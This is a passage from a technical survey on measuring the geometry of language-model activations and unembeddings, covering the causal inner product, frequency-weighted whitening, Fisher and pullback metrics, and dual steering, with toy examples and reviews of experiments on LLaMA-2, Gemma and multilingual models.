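Nguyen and Leng give an equivalent formula for the length of an activation difference u. If C is the matrix whose rows are the n centred unembedding vectors, the length is ‖Cu‖/√n, the root mean square of the centred logit changes. To find steering directions, they collect activation differences between contrasting prompts, divide each by its length and add the results. They tried both this length and the Euclidean length.

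### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only three tokens, "cat", "Monday" and "Tuesday", with unembedding vectors (4, 0), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their mean is zero, so the variances of the two coordinates are (16 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8 and (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Their covariance is zero. The matrix Q, used for activations, is therefore diagonal with entries 8 and 2/3, and the matrix M, used for unembedding differences, is diagonal with entries 1/8 and 3/2.

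| Activation step | Change in logits: cat, Monday, Tuesday | Squared length, Euclidean | Squared length, Q = Cov(γ) | Squared length if M is used by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +4, −2, −2 | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| (0, 1) | 0, +1, −1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | +4, −1, −3 | 2 | 8.67 | 1.63 |

The first step changes the log-odds of "cat" over either "Monday" or "Tuesday" by 6, and the second changes the log-odds of "Monday" over "Tuesday" by 2. Under Q, the first step is about 3.5 times as long as the second. Using M by mistake inverts this ratio.

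Under M, the squared distance between any two of the three unembedding vectors is 6. This follows from the simplex result in the previous section, because M whitens three affinely independent points by their own covariance. LLaMA-2 7B has 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, so its unembedding vectors cannot all be equidistant.

Q is the same at every activation and weights every token equally. If the context already rules out "cat", a small step along (1, 0) barely changes the model's probabilities, but Q still gives (1, 0) a squared length of 8. The Fisher metric addresses this by weighting each token by its current probability.

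The derivation applies only to λ. Park and colleagues left the extension to intermediate layers for future work. Nguyen and Leng apply Cov(γ)^(1/2) to activation differences from earlier layers too, but at those layers it no longer gives the variance of the model's logit changes.

### Comparison with activation whitening

The usual causal inner product whitens the unembedding vectors, but for activations it is quite different from whitening by the activation covariance. One uses Q = Cov(γ) and the other uses Q = Cov(λ)⁻¹. They give the same relative distances and angles if and only if

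Cov(γ) = c Cov(λ)⁻¹ for some c > 0

This would hold if Cov(γ) were proportional to the inverse of Cov(λ), so that the unembedding vectors varied most where the activations vary least. If Cov(γ) is instead proportional to Cov(λ), whitening gives the most weight to directions with low activation variance, while the causal product gives the most weight to those with high activation variance.

Suppose the activation and unembedding covariances have the same principal axes. For an axis with activation variance s² and unembedding variance t², the Euclidean product gives a weight of 1, whitening gives 1/s², and the causal product gives t². The axis's contribution to the average squared distance between activations is therefore proportional to s² under the Euclidean product, equal to that of every other axis after whitening, and proportional to s²t² under the causal product. In the table, the activation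 variances along two axes are assumed to be 9 and 1.

| Unembedding variances | Share of the first direction, Euclidean | Share, activation whitening | Share, causal product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 and 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 50% | 99% |

In the last row, the causal product makes the high-variance direction more dominant, whereas whitening removes its dominance. The causal product can increase the influence of large-variance coordinates instead of reducing it, depending on whether those coordinates also vary a lot between unembedding vectors.

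When Cov(γ) is close to a multiple of the identity, the causal and Euclidean products nearly agree. Nguyen and Leng found that the singular values of C lay in a narrow range in the 7B and 13B LLaMA-2 chat models, and suggested that this was why their two lengths led to similar steering directions.

The eigenvalues of Cov(γ)Cov(λ) show how far the causal product and activation whitening disagree, and they don't change under reparameterisation. Each eigenvalue is the ratio of the causal squared length to the whitened squared length along one direction. In the three rows of the table, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, then 9 and 1, then 81 and 1. Switching metrics can therefore change the ratio of two distances by a factor of up to 1, 3 or 9, respectively.

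### Weighting the vocabulary

The formula for Cov(γ) gives every token equal weight, although tokens differ enormously in frequency. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, report that in large English corpora "the" makes up about 6 per cent of the words and "isotropy" about 3 in 100 million. They argue that means and covariances of word vectors should be weighted by these frequencies. A table of word vectors contains each word only once, however common it is, so an unweighted average mostly describes rare words.

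With weights p(y) that sum to 1, the covariance becomes

Cov_p(γ) = Σ_y p(y)(γ_y − μ_p)(γ_y − μ_p)ᵀ, where μ_p = Σ_y p(y)γ_y

Yokoi and colleagues compared both weightings on STS-B, a sentence similarity benchmark. They used GloVe and Word2Vec word vectors, and activations from BERT and RoBERTa.

| Vectors | Unprocessed | Whitened, equal weights | Whitened, frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
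| Word2Vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT-base | 63.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 60.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

Frequency weighting did better in all four cases. For BERT and RoBERTa, Yokoi and colleagues simulated equal weights by dividing each activation by its word's frequency. Frequency weighting required no extra step, because a corpus produces an activation each time a word occurs. Ordinary activation whitening is therefore already frequency-weighted, while the usual causal product is not, so comparing the two also means comparing different weightings.

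These scores are evidence about sentence similarity, not about whether separable concepts are orthogonal. Park and colleagues chose uniform sampling because concepts that can vary independently may still be correlated in text. Suppose the word frequencies in the toy model are 40 per cent each for "king" and "queen", 15 per cent for "roi" and 5 per cent for "reine", so that the French words are more often male. The angle between gender and language under Cov_p(γ)⁻¹ then falls from 90° to 78°.

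Equal weights do not guarantee a right angle either. If the tokeniser splits "reine" into pieces and the other three words keep equal weights, the angle falls to 60°. A real vocabulary has thousands of other tokens that can reduce the effect of such gaps, but it also has many word fragments, and its balance of languages depends on how the tokeniser was built. So the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary is partly an assumption about the tokeniser.

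Yokoi and colleagues also connect the weighting to the probability model behind the vectors:

P(w | c) ∝ π(w) exp(wᵀc)

where w in the exponent is the word's vector, c is the context's vector and π(w) is a fixed factor for each word. In their account, Word2Vec corresponds to π(w) equal to the word's frequency, so the dot product does not have to encode how common the word is. Language models with an ordinary softmax correspond to a constant π, and their dot products must encode frequency too. Frequency-weighted whitening moves vectors towards the Word2Vec form. That may improve similarity scores, but it is not a reason to prefer frequency weights when the aim is to describe the outputs of a softmax model.

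Weighting by word frequency has opposite effects on unembedding vectors and activations. For unembedding vectors, the metric is the inverse of Cov_p(γ), so the weights shrink the directions in which common words differ, and rare words stand out more. For activations, the metric is Cov_p(γ) itself, so changes in the logits of common words count for more. In the three-token model, if "cat" has a frequency of 2 per cent and each day 49 per cent, the squared length of the activation step (1, 0), which separates "cat" from the days, falls from 8 under equal weights to 0.71, while that of (0, 1) rises from 0.67 to 0.98.

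## Tests of the causal inner product and disputes over them

Park and colleagues tested the usual causal inner product, M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, on LLaMA-2 7B. They used 27 concepts: 22 from a standard collection of word analogies (such as male → female and country → capital), four pairs of languages, and frequent → infrequent. Each concept had between 4 and 63 counterfactual pairs of single-token words. To get a concept's direction, they averaged the differences across its pairs and scaled the result to length 1 under M.

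### Shared directions and near-zero products

If a concept has a direction, the difference between the words in each counterfactual pair should point roughly that way. Park and colleagues left out one pair at a time, estimated the direction from the others, and projected the omitted pair's difference onto it. For comparison, they also projected the differences between 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lay much further along the direction than the random ones. The exception was thing → part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". These results support the existence of concept directions but provide little evidence about M, because parallel differences stay parallel after any invertible linear map.

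The test of M itself uses a heatmap of the absolute inner products between all 351 pairs of concepts. Most values are close to zero, as they should be for causally separable concepts. The larger values form blocks, mainly among the verb concepts and among the language pairs.

The blocks follow partly from algebra. If the word lists match, German → Spanish equals (French → Spanish) minus (French → German), so no inner product can make all three orthogonal. If the three languages were equally far apart, any two of these contrasts would have an absolute cosine of 0.5. The same applies to the verb concepts, because six of them are the contrasts between four verb forms.

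Capitalisation is more informative because its definition isn't tied to any language. The concept lower → upper has a noticeable inner product with every language pair except French → Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while English and German each have their own.

They also checked that male → female and English → French are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. With this M, being uncorrelated is the same as being orthogonal, so the check adds no independent evidence.

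### Probing and steering

Park and colleagues next used the French → Spanish direction as a probe on a few hundred passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. This direction separated the two languages, but the male → female direction did not. The probe computes γ̄_Wᵀλ, which involves no inner product on either space. M affects only the scale of γ̄_W, so any other choice of M would have led to the same result.

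Steering does depend on M. Park and colleagues wrote 15 contexts with ChatGPT after which LLaMA-2 predicts "king", and added αCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W to the last-layer activation. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" then change by

α γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ (γ_queen − γ_king)

The shift is α times the causal inner product between the concept's direction and the difference between the two words' vectors. The formula does not include the context, so the shift is the same in all 15 contexts. Steering along male → female raised "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed "King" relative to "king". Steering along French → Spanish had little effect on either comparison. Adding γ̄_W itself would have produced shifts given by the Euclidean inner product instead. The experiment therefore tests the same orthogonality as the heatmap, but with individual word pairs.

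The model's top predictions also changed. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king" at α = 0 and "queen" from α = 0.2, and "king" had left the top five by α = 0.4. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman", with "queen" second. The log-odds between two chosen words can't predict such changes because they leave out the rest of the vocabulary.

### How much the choice of product matters in LLaMA-2 and Gemma

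In an appendix, Park and colleagues repeat the heatmap with the Euclidean inner product for LLaMA-2 7B and Gemma-2B. They compare the heatmaps by eye and give no summary number.

| Model | Euclidean product | Causal product |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, with exceptions | Most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, fewer exceptions |
| Gemma-2B | Does not reflect the concepts' meaning | Separable concepts nearly orthogonal |

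In LLaMA-2, the Euclidean and causal inner products differ only slightly, and for a few concepts. Frequent → infrequent has large Euclidean inner products with many concepts it should be separable from, and the causal inner product reduces them. English → French has small Euclidean inner products with the other language pairs. Its causal inner products with French → German and French → Spanish are large, but the one with German → Spanish, which involves neither English nor French, stays near zero.

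Park and colleagues were surprised that the Euclidean product worked so well in LLaMA-2. They suggest that initialisation or an implicit effect of training may have spread the unembedding vectors almost evenly in all directions. They also note that Gemma uses the same vectors for input embeddings and unembeddings, which may give the origin a meaning.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) measured this spread in more recent models in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. They divided the largest eigenvalue of the unembedding matrix's second moment, which is the covariance without centring, by the smallest. The ratio was about 2,600 in Qwen3-0.6B, 25,000 in Llama-3.2-3B and 160,000 in Gemma-2-2b. At 160,000, switching inner products can change the ratio between two distances by a factor of up to 400, although the lack of centring may inflate this figure. The near-agreement in LLaMA-2 therefore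 may not hold in other models.

### Categories and hierarchies

Counterfactual pairs cannot express a feature like "is an animal", which has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to such features in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They worked in the whitened space that tokens and contexts share, using the coordinates g and ℓ from the previous section with the average unembedding vector as the origin.

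Steering towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat". The steering vector ℓ_animal must therefore have the same product with every animal word. With a suitable origin, there is a positive number b such that

ℓ_animalᵀ g(y) = b for every animal word y, and 0 for every other word

The follow-up sets the squared length of ℓ_animal equal to b. This gives the feature a definite length as well as a direction, so vectors for different features can be added and subtracted.

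The main theorem predicts right angles within a hierarchy. For example, ℓ_animal should be orthogonal to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal and to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal, because making the output more about animals should not change the odds of a bird over a mammal. These angles are between steering vectors, so they depend on the whitening. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, corresponds to a polytope with its members' vectors as corners.

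Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, they estimated ℓ with a version of linear discriminant analysis. They report largely similar results for LLaMA-3-8B.

Steering worked on average. Adding the normalised plant → animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 and lowered the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only 0.06. But the reptile–mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, and a shift of that size multiplies or divides a pair's odds by more than three.

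### Nonsense categories give the same picture

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, other researchers ran the same code on categories that should not have this geometry: a list of emotion words and five "nonsense" categories of about 100 random words each. The nonsense categories showed the same right angles as the animals and also formed a simplex. So did joy and sadness, which the researchers expected to point in opposite directions. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost everything almost orthogonal.

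Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal. If the first axis points along a fixed unit vector, the cosine between that vector and a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry have equal averages, so the average squared cosine is 1/d and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. This gives the 0.016 mentioned earlier for LLaMA-2 7B, where d = 4,096, and 0.022 for Gemma-2B, where d = 2,048. Even the largest of 351 random cosines in 4,096 dimensions is typically only about 0.05.

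Real unembedding vectors are not spread evenly, but whitening makes them so. Take two independent random words whose centred vectors have covariance eigenvalues c₁, …, c_d. The typical size of their inner product, divided by their average squared length, is

√(c₁² + … + c_d²) / (c₁ + … + c_d)

If one of 2,048 directions has 30 per cent of the variance and the others share the rest equally, this ratio is 0.30. Whitening makes all the eigenvalues equal, which lowers the ratio to its minimum, 1/√d. Unrelated words therefore overlap as little as possible after whitening, whatever they mean, so we should expect a heatmap full of near-zero values by default.

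Nested categories add right angles of their own. Suppose a model had no more tokens than dimensions. Whitening without centring would then turn the token vectors into orthogonal unit vectors, as it did with the training examples of Wadia and colleagues. In that case the vector that the follow-up assigns to a category is simply the average of its words. Take the category "toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus" and the subcategory "toaster, penguin". In coordinates for these four words:

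- The category's vector is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), with squared length ¼.
- The subcategory's vector is (½, ½, 0, 0).
- Their inner product is also ¼, so the category's vector is exactly orthogonal to the difference between the two.

The same calculation works for any subset of any category, even an arbitrary one. Gemma has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal, but most pairs can be nearly orthogonal.

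The polytopes are weaker evidence than the right angles, because a category's polytope is defined as the convex hull of its members' vectors, and any set of vectors has a convex hull. In a 2,048-dimensional space, up to 2,049 points in general position are the corners of a simplex, so five nonsense categories form a simplex just as five kinds of animal do.

### The shuffled controls

The ICLR 2025 version of the follow-up includes controls for this problem. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which keeps the vectors and the whitening the same but breaks the link between the vectors and the words' meanings.

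They estimated each noun category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. With the real vectors, held-out members came out near 1 and random words near 0. With shuffled vectors, held-out members also came out near 0. The vector for "animal" thus generalizes to animal words not used to estimate it, which a vector estimated from a random list of words would not do.

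The test of right angles was less clear at first. When Park and colleagues used all the words, shuffled vectors gave the same right angles as real ones, as the toaster example predicts. They then drew a separate 70 per cent sample for each category, so that a subcategory's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. Only the real vectors kept their right angles. Park and colleagues point out that the shuffled vectors' cosine of −0.2 is large for such a high-dimensional space.

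The simple model with orthogonal tokens explains this value. The parent's sample now contains only about 70 per cent of the words in the subcategory's sample. If the parent has r times as many words as the subcategory, the cosine becomes

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4)

which is −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.16 for r = 4. Real vectors avoid this shift because the parent's vector also has the right product with words missing from its sample. The control therefore tests the same ability to generalise as the held-out projections do.

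Another control replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines moved far from zero. Unrelated vectors can produce this result because the difference between a child vector c and a parent vector p contains −p. If p and c are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71. The control shows that true parents differ from random ones, but nested nonsense categories would also pass it.

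Sibling categories avoid the problem because neither word list contains the other. In the real model, the vectors for mammal and bird have a substantial cosine similarity, as the theory predicts for categories with the same parent. After shuffling, the similarity between siblings disappears, while parents and children stay similar because they share words.

In a poster on the ICLR paper, Golechha and colleagues still maintained that random data give similar results. This is true of the animal plots, the polytopes and the right angles between nested categories, which don't distinguish meaningful categories from arbitrary ones, but not of the results for held-out words and siblings. Those two results show that the unembedding vectors encode WordNet categories, but they don't show that Cov(γ)⁻¹ is the right inner product, because the shuffled controls change the vectors and keep the whitening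 fixed.

The disagreement about joy and sadness is partly about what an angle should mean. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* objects that if opposites are orthogonal, steering both ways becomes impossible. Under the causal definition, however, orthogonality depends on whether two features can vary independently, and a review of a tragicomedy could make words for both joy and sadness more likely. A researcher can still steer between them by adding or subtracting ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness, which raises one and lowers the other even if the two vectors are orthogonal. Someone who wants angles to express similarity of meaning still has reason to prefer another inner product.

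### Applications to multilingual models

Two papers from 2026 apply the causal product to language concepts. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues studied how far languages behave as separable concepts. Acharya and colleagues tried to transfer concept directions from one language to another. In the table, Σ is the second-moment matrix of one language's unembedding vectors, with a constant added to every eigenvalue.

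| Work | Matrix and vectors | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marinov and colleagues | Cov(γ)⁻¹ on unembedding differences | Random word pairs, but not the Euclidean product or shuffled vectors | Contrasts without a common language nearly orthogonal |
| Acharya and colleagues, transport | Σ^(−1/2) on last-layer activation differences | Euclidean alignment and random eigenvectors | No gain over either |
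| Acharya and colleagues, steering | Eigenvectors of Σ, on activations at four intermediate layers | High-variance against low-variance components | Expected difference in three of five models |

Marinov and colleagues computed all 28 pairwise contrasts among four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Translated word pairs generally aligned with their contrast's direction better than random pairs did, though less clearly for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

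The near-orthogonality is hard to interpret. If the eight languages were equidistant, the 210 pairs of contrasts without a common language would have a cosine of 0, and the other 168 would have an absolute cosine of 0.5. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening alone can make directions nearly orthogonal, so they concentrate on the departures from zero, which tend to follow known similarities between languages. They also state that the causal product reduces overlap between languages, but they show no Euclidean heatmap for comparison. They find that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron, but almost any four points would. The relative distances within the tetrahedron are more informative, and closely related languages did lie closer together.

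Acharya and colleagues tested the causal inner product against alternatives. For each concept, they averaged activation differences between word pairs in one language. They multiplied the result by that language's Σ^(−1/2), rotated it to match a second language, and multiplied it by the second language's Σ^(1/2). They then measured its cosine with the concept's actual direction in the second language.

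Across 17 models and four language pairs, this method beat a plain Euclidean rotation in 50.3 per cent of cases, with an average gain in cosine of 0.0009. Replacing the eigenvectors of Σ with random ones, while keeping the eigenvalues, gave 51.0 per cent and 0.0010. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the causal directions contribute nothing detectable and that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions, though the average gain is so small that there is hardly any benefit.

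However, the experiment is not a fair test of the causal product. The vectors are activation differences, and mapping them to the whitened space requires multiplying them by Σ^(1/2), the square root of the unembedding covariance. Acharya and colleagues multiplied them by Σ^(−1/2) instead, which shrinks the directions that the causal product would stretch. They also added 0.1 to every eigenvalue of Σ. If most eigenvalues are much smaller than that, the adjusted Σ is nearly a multiple of the identity, and a tie with the Euclidean method is unsurprising. The result does show that whitening activations with Σ^(−1/2) does not help with this task.

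Another of their findings fits the causal theory better. They ordered the eigenvectors of Σ from highest to lowest variance and added up a concept vector's squared length along them until it reached half the total. For activation differences, the eigenvectors needed to reach that point covered 93 per cent of the total variance on average, compared with 76 per cent for random vectors. Activation differences therefore lie mostly in directions where unembedding vectors vary little. In the four models tested, differences between unembedding vectors for the same kinds of concept tended to lie in high-variance directions.

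Acharya and colleagues suggest that transformers may rotate concepts into these low-variance directions. But the unification theorem already predicts such a contrast, because a concept's steering direction is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, and multiplying by the inverse covariance enlarges the components with the least variance. The match is only qualitative, because the activations came from isolated words and Σ was not centred.

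### Intermediate layers

The follow-up states that whitening by the unembedding covariance works only for the final layer, and that the geometry of internal layers is an open question. Acharya and colleagues' steering experiment gives some indication of how well the matrix applies to internal layers. They split each concept vector into components along the top and bottom 10 per cent of the eigenvectors of Σ, and added one component at a time at four layers between 50 and 87 per cent of the model's depth. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

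If the unembedding covariance correctly measured the size of a change at these layers, the high-variance component should do more damage than the low-variance component. In Gemma-2-2b, at one steering strength, the high-variance component raised perplexity by 4.8 per cent and the low-variance component raised it by 1.8 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 383 and 223 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, most clearly at low strength. In Mistral-7B there was no significant difference, and in Qwen2.5-3B the low-variance component did more damage at the higher of two strengths. Acharya and colleagues chose which strengths to report after seeing results across the full range, so even the positive results need confirmation.

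The exceptions are unsurprising because Cov(γ) contains no information about the layers above an intermediate activation. Those layers can amplify a direction that the unembedding matrix barely uses, or suppress one that it uses heavily.

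## Metrics from the model's local output sensitivity

The causal product measures all activation differences with the same matrix, Cov(γ), so a given change in logits has the same length in every context, even though its effect on the probabilities varies. For example, if there are only two possible next tokens and their logits are equal, raising one logit by 2 moves that token's probability from 50 to 88 per cent. If that token's logit is already 6 higher than the other's, the same increase moves its probability only from 99.75 to 99.97 per cent. A metric that reflects changes in probability therefore has to vary from point to point, as the Fisher metric does. The Fisher metric also extends to earlier layers, where Cov(γ) no longer describes the model's output.

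### From KL divergence to a matrix

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL(P ‖ P′) is the average of log(P/P′) over outcomes drawn from P, and its unit is the nat. Write P_λ for the model's next-token distribution at the activation λ, and take a small step u. The softmax formula gives, for each token y,

log P(y | λ) − log P(y | λ + u) = A(λ + u) − A(λ) − uᵀγ_y

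Averaging over tokens drawn from P_λ gives

KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ+u) = A(λ + u) − A(λ) − uᵀE[γ | λ]

where E[γ | λ] is the mean unembedding vector, with each token weighted by its current probability. This vector is also the gradient of A at λ, so the first-order terms of the expansion cancel. The matrix of second derivatives of A is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the same weights. What remains is

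KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ+u) = ½ uᵀ Cov[γ | λ] u + terms of third order in u

Setting Q(λ) = Cov[γ | λ] makes the squared length of a small step equal to twice the KL divergence it causes. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the same matrix from the definition of Fisher information, which is the covariance of the gradient of log P(y | λ). For a softmax, that gradient is γ_y − E[γ | λ].

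As with the causal product, the squared length of a step is the variance of the logit changes it produces, but each token is now weighted by its probability. In the earlier three-token model, with "cat" at (4, 0), "Monday" at (−2, 1) and "Tuesday" at (−2, −1), the lengths change as follows.

| Activation λ | Probabilities: cat, Monday, Tuesday | Squared length of (1, 0) | Squared length of (0, 1) |
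|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 8 | 0.67 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.1%, 49.9%, 49.9% | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 99.5%, 0.25%, 0.25% | 0.18 | 0.005 |

The causal inner product gives 8 and 0.67 in every row. Under the Fisher metric, the step that separates "cat" from the days is long only when the model gives substantial probability to both.

These lengths are accurate only for small steps. From (0, 0), the formula predicts a divergence of 0.040 nats for the step (0.1, 0), and the exact value is 0.042. For the step to (1, 0), it predicts 4, and the exact value is 2.9. For the return step from (1, 0), it predicts 0.09, and the exact value is 1.06. A researcher therefore can't use the matrix at either end to measure the distance between two activations that are far apart, and has to add up the lengths of many short steps along a path.

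*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) uses Chentsov's theorem to justify choosing the Fisher metric over other ways of measuring differences between distributions. The theorem states that, up to overall scale, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same under all transformations that preserve statistical information. Because the theorem is about distributions, not activations, applying the Fisher metric to activations is still a decision to count only the differences that change the model's output.

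### The causal matrix as a special case

When every token has the same probability, Cov[γ | λ] weights the vocabulary equally and becomes Cov(γ). The causal product on activations is therefore the Fisher metric at a uniform prediction, which occurs at λ = 0, where all logits are zero. No input to an RMSNorm model produces that activation, because the normalised vector has a fixed non-zero length before the gains multiply it.

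Weighting tokens by frequency doesn't remove the difference. Let p be the average of the model's predictions over many contexts, which is close to the token frequencies if the model is well calibrated. The law of total covariance then gives

Cov_p(γ) = average of Cov[γ | λ] + covariance of E[γ | λ] across contexts

The frequency-weighted matrix thus exceeds the average Fisher matrix by an amount that reflects how much predictions differ between contexts, and this amount can be most of the total. If half the contexts in the three-token model have λ = (−1, 0) and half have λ = (1, 0), the step (1, 0) has a frequency-weighted squared length of 9.0 but an average Fisher squared length of 0.11. In both kinds of context, the model is nearly certain whether the next token is "cat" or a day, so a short step along (1, 0) changes its predictions little. Steps in this direction are long under the Fisher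 metric only between the two activations, where no context in this example lies.

### Earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the rest of the network computes λ from h. Call this function f, so that λ = f(h). Its Jacobian J is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which λ_i changes with h_j. A small step u from h moves λ by about Ju. Writing H for Cov[γ | λ] and substituting Ju into the expansion gives

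KL ≈ ½ (Ju)ᵀH(Ju) = ½ uᵀGu, with G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric. Unlike the unembedding covariance, it accounts for the layers after h. If B is the Jacobian of one layer and G′ is the metric just after that layer, the metric just before it is BᵀG′B. This lengthens directions that the layer amplifies and shortens those it suppresses.

The pullback metric passes the reparameterisation test at every layer. If a researcher replaces h by Ah and adjusts the later layers to compensate, J becomes JA⁻¹ and G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹. The step u becomes Au, so its squared length is still uᵀGu.

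At the last layer, Q(λ) depends only on λ. At earlier layers, f also depends on the rest of the text, because later attention blocks read activations at other positions. J describes the effect of changing h with those other activations held fixed. In principle, the same h could have different matrices G in different contexts, so a path between activations from different texts needs a rule for choosing the context at each point.

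G takes a lot of computation to build in full. When d is 4,096, J has about 16.8 million entries, and assembling it takes thousands of derivative calculations for each context. Picozzi instead computes the product Gv for a chosen vector v, using one forward and one backward derivative pass. The squared length of a single step u is even simpler to compute, because uᵀGu is the variance of the logit changes Ju under the model's current prediction.

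A feature manifold requires only part of G. Mabrok restricts the metric to directions tangent to the manifold, and it has to be positive definite only in those directions. For a curve h(z), such as the months parameterised by z, the restricted metric is one number at each point, h′(z)ᵀGh′(z), where h′(z) is the derivative.

### Two kinds of straight line

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* studies larger steps in the last layer. It describes each distribution with two sets of coordinates, the activation λ and the mean unembedding m(λ) = E[γ | λ]. Each set has its own straight lines, and such a space is called dually flat in information geometry, the field that applies geometry to probability distributions. Neither kind of line is generally the shortest route under the Fisher metric.

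Interpolating linearly between two contexts in λ averages their logits, while doing so in m averages their mean unembeddings. The three-token model shows the difference when one context favours "Monday" and the other favours "Tuesday".

| | cat | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| Second context | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Midpoint in λ | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Midpoint in m | 9% | 45.5% | 45.5% |

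The midpoint in λ gives more weight to tokens that are possible in both contexts, so the probability of "cat" rises from 9 to 32 per cent although it is not likely in either context. The midpoint in m keeps tokens that are likely in either context. Park and colleagues compare the first result to AND and the second to OR. They prove that the midpoint in λ minimises the average KL divergence from the new distribution to the two originals, and that the midpoint in m minimises the average divergence in the opposite direction.

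Here the midpoint in m is exactly the average of the two distributions. In a real model, d is much smaller than the vocabulary, so usually no activation produces the exact average. The midpoint in m then has the same mean unembedding as the average, but its probabilities may differ.

Park and colleagues found the same contrast in trained models. The midpoint in λ between a context that leads to "Paris" and one that leads to "Berlin" suppressed both cities and favoured shared continuations such as "the" and "called". In an image–caption model, the midpoint in λ between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog.

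No fixed inner product can reproduce the midpoint in m, because changing Q changes lengths and angles in λ but not straight lines or midpoints. This is a stronger objection to a flat geometry than an argument over which matrix to use, but it matters only for interpolating between activations or following a path between them.

### Steering with a dual vector

A linear probe assigns each activation the number βᵀλ, plus a constant. Under a change of coordinates, β transforms like an unembedding vector, so it belongs with m and not with λ. Park and colleagues therefore propose dual steering, which adds a multiple of β to m(λ). For a small step, the corresponding change Δλ in the activation solves

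Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ

where ε is a small positive number. At a uniform prediction, Δλ is a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹β, which is the causal product's steering direction. At other predictions the matrix differs, so the algorithm recomputes it after every step.

Among all activations with a chosen probe value c, dual steering finds the λ that minimises KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ), where λ₀ is the starting point. The gradient of this divergence with respect to λ is m(λ) − m(λ₀). At a minimum, the gradient has a zero dot product with every direction that leaves βᵀλ unchanged, so it is a multiple of β.

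Minimising the total change is not the same as protecting unrelated words. For example, steering the context "He is my" from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Park and colleagues split the divergence into two terms:

total KL = s × KL of the concept + KL of everything else

Here s is the total initial probability of all words that belong to a male–female pair. If the probe value fully determines how probability divides between male and female words, the concept term is the same for every candidate λ, and dual steering minimises the other term. Splitting the expression into these two terms also assumes that probability divides between male and female in the same proportion for every pair.

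### Results in Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues compared dual steering with Euclidean steering, which adds β to λ directly. They tested three changes of verb form and a change from English to French in Gemma-3-4B, Google's language model, with over 300 word pairs and contexts from web text. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, using the caption's vector as λ and the image vectors as γ. For each concept, the probe was the difference between the averages of two groups of contexts, computed in either λ or m.

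Both methods reached the target concept, but dual steering generally preserved the rest of the distribution better at equal target probability. Park and colleagues measured preservation by the probability on concept pairs, the KL divergence of everything else, and changes in the ranking of off-target items. They report the comparisons as curves, without a summary number.

In one Gemma example, the context ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Partway through steering towards third-person verbs, the Euclidean method moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In a MetaCLIP-2 example, the caption was "a photo of one cat" and the target was a dog. Euclidean steering temporarily made a picture of both animals the most likely image, while dual steering moved probability from the cat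 pictures to the matching dog pictures.

Euclidean steering also did well in some cases, mainly with probes computed in λ. For several concepts, it kept the probability on the word pairs nearly constant and the off-target divergence low, although the ranking of other words could still shift considerably. The theorem's assumption about the probe fails in practice. At the same probe value, the dual-steered activations typically gave the target concept a lower probability than natural test contexts did, so the probe value does not fully determine the concept.

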